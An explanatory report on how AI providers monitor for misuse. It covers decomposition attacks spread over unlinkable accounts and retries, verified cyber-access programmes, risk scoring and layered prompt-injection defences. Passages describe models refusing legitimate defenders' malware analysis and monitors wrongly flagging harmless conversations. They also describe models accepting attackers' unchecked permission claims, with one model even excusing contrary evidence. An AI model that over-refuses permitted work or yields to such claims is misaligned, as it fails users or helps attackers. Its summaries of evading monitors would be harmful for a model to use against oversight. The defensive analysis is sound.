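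The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers. People developing a jailbreak try many variations, often under several accounts, and the variations end up close together. The monitor flagged activity more often as related activity built up in other sessions, whereas a longer history within one conversation helped only at first. Catching ordinary jailbreaks may be the more practical use, since repeated attempts leave far more evidence than a few well-chosen questions. Brown and colleagues say their monitor doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the pieces of a task can still hide them.

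### The same requests in two possible worlds

A better embedding would find more of the disguised pieces, but Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a limit remains however well a monitor reads the requests.

Requests A, B and C in the table could come from one contestant who controls all three accounts and combines the answers to win the quiz unfairly. They could also come from three pupils in different towns who are doing their homework and never meet. If the quiz company has no way to link the accounts, it can't tell these cases apart, because the wording, accounts, order and times are the same in both. The cases differ only in where the answers go after they leave the service.

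Any monitor must therefore make the same decisions in both worlds, because when each of the requests A, B and C arrives, the monitor has the same history and the same new request in both. If it makes some decisions at random, the probabilities are also the same. Allowing all three requests lets the contestant cheat in the first world, and blocking any of them turns away an innocent pupil in the second.

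Reading the model's answers or internal activations doesn't help, since these are also the same in both worlds. Perfectly understanding what each request is for wouldn't help either, because the monitor could identify C as supplying the last missing fact and still be unable to determine whether anybody has the other two.

This doesn't mean that a company can do nothing. It can still choose how to trade attacks against refusals, and Sun and colleagues work out the best trade available. Suppose first that the attacker gets only one attempt at each piece, and that nothing about the accounts separates attackers from other people. The lowest possible success rate is then

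1 − B/D, or zero if B is larger than D,

where B is the average number of harmless requests that the company is willing to block for each attempted attack. D is the number it would have to block to stop the attack every time. For a single task, D is the number of harmless requests for whichever piece the fewest other people want, because blocking one piece is enough.

Suppose that 40 pupils ask when Shakespeare died, 25 ask about Spanish novelists and 10 ask when Cervantes died. Blocking the question about Cervantes turns away the fewest pupils, so D is 10. If the company will turn away only two pupils per quiz on average, it can block that question for everyone in one quiz out of five. The contestant succeeds in the other four, so the success rate is 1 − 2/10, or 80%.

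The company can stop the contestant while blocking fewer pupils if the pupils always use the same long-standing school accounts and the contestant uses new ones, because it can then refuse the question only to new accounts. In the study's data, stopping every attack this way meant blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same pieces, compared with 17.5% when harmless users came through new accounts too.

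### What retries change

Real attackers can usually try again, which changes the results a great deal. As with any filter, they learn from each decision, but the company can't learn as much because it never finds out whether a block stopped an attacker or a student.

Suppose that for each piece, there is a wording that gets through 20% of the time. With 16 tries at each, the attacker has a 97% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁶) of getting a particular piece and about a 92% chance of getting all three. To prevent this, the company would have to block at least one piece every time, however the request is worded, and so refuse it to every pupil too. Sun and colleagues prove that if the share of harmless requests blocked is held at any fixed, low level, the attacker's success rate approaches 100% as the number of retries grows.

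Part of that result depends on how the company counts refusals. If a pupil asks 16 times and is refused each time, that counts as 16 blocked requests, which quickly uses up the company's allowance. If the company counted each person it turned away only once, the best possible trade-off would be the same with or without retries. The paper gives both versions. Retries are still dangerous in practice, because existing monitors don't block the same piece consistently, so an attacker with several tries can get it through.

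The researchers tested ten policies on 91 harmful programming tasks, split into 365 pieces of code, and on 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A policy was allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or broke one of these limits. On kinds of task they had not seen before, the policies that stayed within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them on the second. When few harmless users wanted the same pieces, one policy cut the attacks' success rate to about 40% on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84% after five attempts.

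One of the ten policies adapted Brown and colleagues' design, and it blocked nothing. This is little evidence of how their monitor would do in practice, because the adaptation used a very small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the harmless requests opened with a longer introduction than that, so the model never reached the question in those.

The researchers also tested a policy that was told exactly which piece each request would supply, so it couldn't misread any of them. When it kept a separate record for each account, as Magnet does, attackers with new accounts always succeeded. When it kept one record for all users together, it stopped every attack but also blocked 22% of the harmless requests for the same pieces. A hypothetical monitor that also knew who would combine the answers stopped every attack and blocked nobody else.

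Whether 22% is too much depends on how many people ask for the pieces. In one of the study's traffic mixtures, only 0.061% of requests were for any of them, so a similar policy would have blocked about one harmless request in 6,500 overall. Sun and colleagues object that such an average makes a burdensome policy look mild, because the whole burden falls on the same few people. That is true, but a company might reasonably accept it for a biological weapon, where few outsiders need the pieces. It would be much harder to accept for common programming work. Real monitors also lack perfect information, and the longer the list of forbidden tasks, the more everyday requests will count as a piece of one.

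### Where the limit applies

The proof and the monitoring results are compatible because they describe different situations. Brown and colleagues' attacks left shared traces, and most of the harmless traffic around them was on other topics. Sun and colleagues surrounded each attack with harmless requests for exactly the same things. They also assumed that attackers can get new accounts that the service cannot link, combine the answers elsewhere, and retry with no real penalty.

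It is unknown how often these conditions hold in practice. Sun and colleagues point out that no public data shows how people share answers or how well companies can link accounts. All their tasks were artificial programming exercises, and a company might have information that their monitors lacked, such as who paid for each account.

Few ordinary customers would send requests as fast and for as long as the attackers in the espionage campaign did, so the attackers' traffic differed from harmless traffic. A group that spread the same work over weeks and many accounts would have come closer to meeting the conditions of the proof, but the slower pace would also have given the targets more time to find the intrusion themselves.

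### What would help, and what it would cost

Reading the requests better can't remove the limit, so Sun and colleagues recommend adding information or restricting what people can do with the answers. Their first suggestion is reliable identity. If the quiz company knew that one person held all three accounts, it could treat them as one, and a record like Magnet's would work again. Payment details, an account's reputation and trusted information about where the answers end up could all help.

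Another approach is to make new accounts expensive. In the example with a 20% chance per try, the contestant needs an average of five tries for each of the three pieces, or 15 accounts if each try uses a new one. Free accounts take only time to create. If each account required a $50 identity check, the attack would cost $750 on average. That might deter a quiz cheat, but it would hardly deter a state intelligence service. It would also shut out many honest people who can't pay or lack the right documents.

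The company can also control how people use the answers. It might let an agent run code only inside a closed environment, limit the agent's tools, or give sensitive help only to users with permission for a particular project. These controls work best when the dangerous product is a program or an action, because the company can keep it inside the environment, but they work badly for facts, which a user can remember.

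Linking requests also reduces privacy, because a monitor can connect today's request with last week's only if someone has stored last week's. Until June 2026, some business customers could use Anthropic's models under zero data retention, meaning the company didn't store their conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this for its most capable models and required 30 days of storage, on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

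Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the rule led companies including Microsoft to restrict their own use of the models, and that Anthropic changed the rule within three months. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a new system that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of the traffic and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Eligible customers could go back to zero retention until the new system was ready. OpenAI has announced a system with a similar purpose, Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts and replies.

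Customer-held storage suits a bank worried about a dishonest employee or a stolen password. But if the customer is the attacker, the warnings would go to them, so it matters a great deal which customers are eligible. Customer-held storage may also make accounts at different companies harder to connect, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the system would connect them. Customers without it remain under the 30-day rule, which has also covered Claude Fable 5.2 since Anthropic added that model to its list on 9 November.

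A monitor has to read users' conversations, even if no employee does, and it will sometimes flag the wrong people. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". They tested monitors on conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful request and nothing harmful happened. Most of the models they used as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. In a live service, some of those flags would interrupt users or send their conversations to a human reviewer.

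Companies could also try to link accounts by what people write, without asking for identification. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) warns that platforms should already assume somebody can link pseudonymous users across accounts, and to their real names, at scale. A company could use the same methods to find attackers, but they would also work on a journalist or a patient who opened a second account to keep some questions private. They might work better on such people, because an attacker's short technical requests probably reveal less about their author than a personal conversation does.

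Sun and colleagues list one less intrusive option, privacy-preserving credentials, which could let people prove that they have only one account without revealing who they are. These would stop the contestant from opening three accounts, but not from asking two friends for help.

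## Enforcement that depends on a risk score

A company that can tell who is asking can answer one person and refuse another who makes the same request. This matters a great deal in cybersecurity, because a filter that reads only the text can't tell a defender from an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes, for example, that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from either.

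OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes that check who a user is and relax some safeguards for those who pass. More generally, a company can combine signs of misuse into a risk score and use the score to set how strictly it treats a request.

### Attackers who simply claim permission

Without an identity check, a model has only the user's word to rely on. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, analyses records that attackers accidentally left exposed, including the prompts they typed into AI coding tools.

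Talos found only simple disguises. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission or to own the equipment, and the model complied. Some attackers described real targets as exercises, and some split the work across sessions.

The models were also inconsistent. In one attacker's logs, a model asked for written authorisation before attacking a live website, but in other conversations it accepted the user's brief claim to own the site. In another case, a model objected that a mass-mailing project targeted people who had never signed up. When the user claimed that the recipients were old customers, the model dropped its objection and even suggested an innocent explanation for the evidence against the claim.

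Refusals often came too late or made no difference. One attacker switched to a model without safeguards, which completed the task. Another already had a working tool by the time the model started refusing.

These attackers carelessly left records behind, and Talos chose its cases to show the range of what it had found. More careful attackers may use cleverer methods and leave no records. The logs therefore show that a plain claim is often enough, but not how common each method is. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers mostly used closed models. A remedy is possible there because the company that runs a closed model can check who is using it.

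Suppose the quiz company lets only its host ask the chatbot for tonight's answer. If the chatbot accepts "I'm the host" as proof, contestants will type it too. A chatbot that understands language better won't solve this, because the host and the contestant type the same words. The company has to check something that a contestant can't type, such as whether the request comes from the host's account. Software outside the model should make this check and set the rules for the conversation. If the model made the check, a contestant could try to persuade it that the check had already succeeded.

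Verifying a security tester's identity doesn't establish that she has permission to attack a particular bank. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore recommends vetting both the user and the intended use. It models user vetting on the "know your customer" checks that governments require of banks to combat money laundering.

### What the two programmes check and unlock

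Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels, all for paying customers.

| Level | Who can apply | What it is for | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Up to 75 |
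| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and organisations also vouch for their security measures. For Red Team Access, a company also has to show that it does red teaming, for example through an accreditation, its testers' professional certificates or a redacted report. In-house teams must confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer.

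Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards and leaves the biology filters unchanged. At every level, Anthropic still prohibits the mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. By default, it stores members' conversations and has people review those its software flags. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

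Some genuine security companies won't qualify. In an earlier version of the rules, from October, Anthropic says it considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that somebody could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. According to OpenAI, individuals can apply only for the lower level, Daybreak Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Daybreak Red covers test attacks and exploit development, and is for approved organisations that go through stronger checks. Both levels are off by default, and members may not pass their access to customers. On the newest models,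 including GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red reduces refusals.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the two levels by how often models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for Red members that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

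Blue access made so little difference because it removes the separate filters but not the model's own refusals. It must help more with ordinary defensive work, which this test did not measure. Red access removes most of the filters and most of the refusals, so a mistake in vetting a Red applicant could do far more harm than one in vetting a Blue applicant.

### From signals to a response

An access level is a crude risk score, with only a few possible values. A finer score could draw on how dangerous the request is, where the conversation has been heading, how the account has behaved, and the setting, such as whether the model can run code or only write it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues similarly that risk depends on the user, signs of trustworthiness and the level of access as well as on the model.

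Depending on the score, the system might answer in full, answer with limits, ask for verification, block the request, send it to a human reviewer or suspend the account. The published design *SAGE* (2026) has five such steps, from a normal answer to an incident process that requires prior outside authorisation. SAGE scores the content and context of a request but not the person making it. This avoids profiling users, but leaves out the information about the user that verified access depends on.

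A fixed rule that blocks every request scoring above one threshold, whoever sends it, is simpler, and easy to test and explain. But a company that wants to be stricter with some users than others needs a scale. *FlexGuard* (2026) sorts requests into five levels of severity, with base scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Using the same classifier, a service for children could block requests that score 50 or above, and a service for adults only those that score 70 or above.

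*SRD-GUARD* (2026) blocks high-risk prompts, passes low-risk ones and handles those in between separately. It rewrites each prompt in several ways and scores the new versions too. If a doubtful prompt looks more dangerous after rewriting, the system passes on the most dangerous-looking version instead of the original, to expose a hidden aim.

Fixed rules still make sense for things that almost no honest user needs. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, from July 2026, lists writing ransomware and stealing data on a large scale as activities that stay blocked even for verified users.

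How should a company combine several signals? One method uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 people who send a certain kind of request intend to misuse the answer, so the odds of misuse are about 1 to 100,000. One user's account then shows three warning signs. Among misusers, these are 20, 10 and 50 times as common as among honest users. If the signs are independent within each group, the new odds are

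(1 / 100,000) × 20 × 10 × 50 = 1 / 10.

Among users who show all three strong warning signs, there is one misuser for every ten honest people, so the probability of misuse is 1/11, or about 9%. The signs have made misuse roughly 9,000 times as likely as before, but the user is still probably innocent.

The independence assumption matters as much here as for layered filters. Suppose the sign worth 10 is a new payment card and the sign worth 50 is a new account. If everyone with a new account also has a new card, the card adds no information. The correct odds are 1 to 100, or about 1%, and a system that multiplied all three numbers would overstate the risk ninefold.

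Evidence of good faith lowers the odds of misuse. If honest users are ten times as likely as misusers to pass an identity check, passing it divides those odds by ten. A typed claim of permission barely changes them, because attackers make it as readily as defenders do.

A probability of 9% can justify some responses but not others. Let *p* be the probability of misuse, *H* the harm that a response would prevent and *c* what the response costs an honest user. The response is worthwhile if

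p × H > (1 − p) × c.

The table sets *H* at 50 and assumes that each response would stop the misuse. All the numbers are invented.

| Response | Cost to an honest user | Worthwhile if the probability of misuse is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for verification | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Block the answer | 1 | 2% |
| Suspend the account | 100 | 67% |

At 9%, the company could reasonably ask for verification or block the answer. If verification would stop the misuse, it is the better choice because it burdens honest users less. Suspending the account would be far too severe. If *H* were much larger, such as the harm from a biological weapon, blocking would make sense at a far lower probability.

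### Why a flag should not lead straight to a ban

Filters with very low error rates still flag mostly innocent people when misuse is rare. If 100 of 10 million conversations are malicious, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest will flag 95 malicious conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones. A company that automatically banned every flagged user would ban about 53 innocent people for each guilty one.

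Wrongful bans accumulate because bans last and people keep using the service. Someone who has 2,000 harmless conversations a year, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, has a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰). At that rate, automatic bans would remove most users this active within a year. In practice, false flags cluster on certain people, so many users would never get one, while a network defender might get one every week.

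Human review is fairer but takes a lot of time. If each of the 5,095 alarms took ten minutes, reviewing them would take about 850 hours. A second automatic check could filter the alarms first. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true and 50 false alarms would remain, which reviewers could read in about 23 hours. The two checks have to make different mistakes, as in Anthropic's cascade.

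Even after the second check, more than a third of the flagged people would be innocent. A flag is a good reason to pause a reply or look more closely, since a mistake then delays an honest user by only a few minutes. A ban needs evidence that a score alone rarely provides, and the banned user needs a way to appeal.

### Layers that share a risk flag

A suspicious sign may be too weak for one layer to act on but useful to the next. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) built a system that passes such signs from one layer to the next. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the chatbot looks up documents before it answers.

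The first layer screens the user's message. If the message looks suspicious but not clearly bad, the layer flags it and lets it through. The middle layer labels each piece of text by its origin, so that the model can give the operator's instructions priority over a document's. The last layer checks the reply, and if the message was flagged, the system sends the reply to a person for review.

Without defences, 71.4% of attacks succeeded on average across three models. With all three layers, 11.3% succeeded, and the system blocked or altered 4.8% of harmless queries. The flag may have contributed little to the drop in successful attacks. Only the first and last layers use it, and when each was used alone, they let through 44.2% and 38.6% of attacks. If they had failed independently, the two together would have let through about 23.9% (44.2 × 38.6 / 71.4), but they let through 26.7%. The flag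 may still have made up for some failures that the layers share, but the researchers never tested the layers without it.

The test was also small and easy, with 284 attacks, each a single message or document, from attackers who didn't know about the defences. The target models were GPT-4o and two small open models, all several years old. The full system also blocked slightly fewer harmless queries than its first layer did alone (4.8% against 5.1%), which is puzzling because later layers can't undo a block. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the middle layer keeps attacks away from the last one, but harmless queries contain no attacks.

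Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, instead keep one running score for a conversation. It combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = 0.35 × D + 0.45 × I + 0.20 × R.

*D* measures how far the conversation has drifted from its original purpose, *I* how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and *R* whether the model is refusing less often than before. If *D* is 0.4, *I* is 0.6 and *R* is 0.5, the score is 0.14 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.51. This exceeds the default threshold of 0.45, so the system issues a warning. A company could also set the system to slow the user down, keep a record or switch to stricter rules.

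The formula is clear but works badly. Mishra and colleagues measured how often a harmful conversation scored higher than a harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened about 60% of the time on their first set of conversations, mostly built from templates, and 52% of the time on a more varied set. One reason may be that the system detected refusals with a list of keywords, which agreed with Llama Guard on only 11.5% of the turns the researchers checked, and a bad signal can make a combined score less accurate than its best component alone.

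A small neural network trained on these and a few other signals did much better, scoring 92% on conversations with human-written attacks. But the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so the network may have partly learned to tell the collections apart. It scored only about 65% on kinds of attack missing from its training. Qwen3Guard, a classifier that reads the whole conversation, scored 99.7% on the same human-written test without hand-made signals.

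In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026), employees of the security company Neural Trust propose combining even more information. They describe a single control point that uses network traffic, the user's identity and role, the format and meaning of a message, and the conversation history. It can block a message, black out part of a reply, redirect the user to a safe answer or alert somebody. It could use verified identity and suspicious wording in the same decision, which a text filter can't do. The paper presents a concept and a broad architecture, so its value still has to be shown in tests like the ones above, whose results are not yet very encouraging.

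### Blocked defenders, identity papers and secret thresholds

The most common complaint is that safeguards stop defenders while attackers get around them. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes asking Claude Code to explain malware that targeted Claude Code's own users. The tool refused and linked to the verification programme. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this burden on defenders the "safety penalty". It cites a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data from the attack, which delayed the response.

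The companies offer verified access to address this, and Anthropic's Defense Access covers the analysis of malicious software. But a two-day decision is too slow for somebody whose network is under attack, so defenders have to apply before they need it. Both companies also warn that approved users may still be blocked while doing legitimate work.

Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that security teams should be able to adjust the safeguards themselves and temporarily lift some of them in authorised circumstances. That would help in an emergency, but an intruder who took over the team's account could lift them too. OpenAI's switch is a reasonable compromise, because approved users can turn it on for the requests that need it and keep the standard safeguards for the rest.

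Other people object to showing identity documents at all. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI asks individuals for a government ID as well as the security key. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) cites a commercial identity-checking service that starts at only $2 per person. The main burden falls on people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a researcher who exposes flaws in a government's surveillance software.

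*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) replies that such checks exist to make an identifiable person accountable for using a powerful system, and to let someone intervene if that person misuses it. This argument is good for Red Team Access but weaker for everyday work, so Anthropic lets unverified users review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts.

Verification also goes wrong. A security researcher reports in a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that they passed the identity check but were still rejected, and that support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. Another user, in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, lost access when a paid plan lapsed and couldn't get verified again after renewing it. Two complaints don't show how common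 such errors are, but both people say they had nobody to appeal to. Anthropic expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and lets people reapply after seven days.

An attacker can also get past the checks by behaving well until approval, stealing a member's account or recruiting an employee. OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse. Approved accounts are more tempting to steal than ordinary ones, so both programmes require stronger logins, and monitoring has to continue after approval. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require even Defense Access members to use phishing-resistant logins.

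Finally, a person can hardly contest a score without knowing how the company arrived at it. In spring 2026, the blog post *Claude Opus 4.7 cyber safeguards verification program* complained that Anthropic hadn't published its criteria for approval, and Anthropic has since published detailed ones. But a company that also revealed its exact thresholds would help attackers stay just below them. Mishra and colleagues suggest telling users which signals contributed most to a decision, and roughly which parts of the conversation, but not the thresholds. This would let an honest user correct a misunderstanding. Criteria for identity and experience are safer to publish than rules about wording, because faking a professional accreditation is much harder than rephrasing a question.

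### Whether it reduces misuse

There is little direct evidence that this kind of enforcement reduces misuse. OpenAI's completion rates show how much help members get at each level, but not what they do with it. Ahmed and colleagues measured attacks on a test system, and Mishra and colleagues measured how well a score separates two kinds of conversation, but neither study followed real users. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their programmes without reporting how many attackers the checks turned away or how many approved members they later removed.

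The Talos logs support the case indirectly. If attackers often succeed with a claim that nobody checks, checking it should stop some of them. A company could measure the effect by applying a new rule to a random half of its accounts and comparing confirmed misuse in the two halves a few months later. A clear fall would show only that misuse had declined on that company's service, because some attackers would move to a model without safeguards, as one in the Talos logs did.
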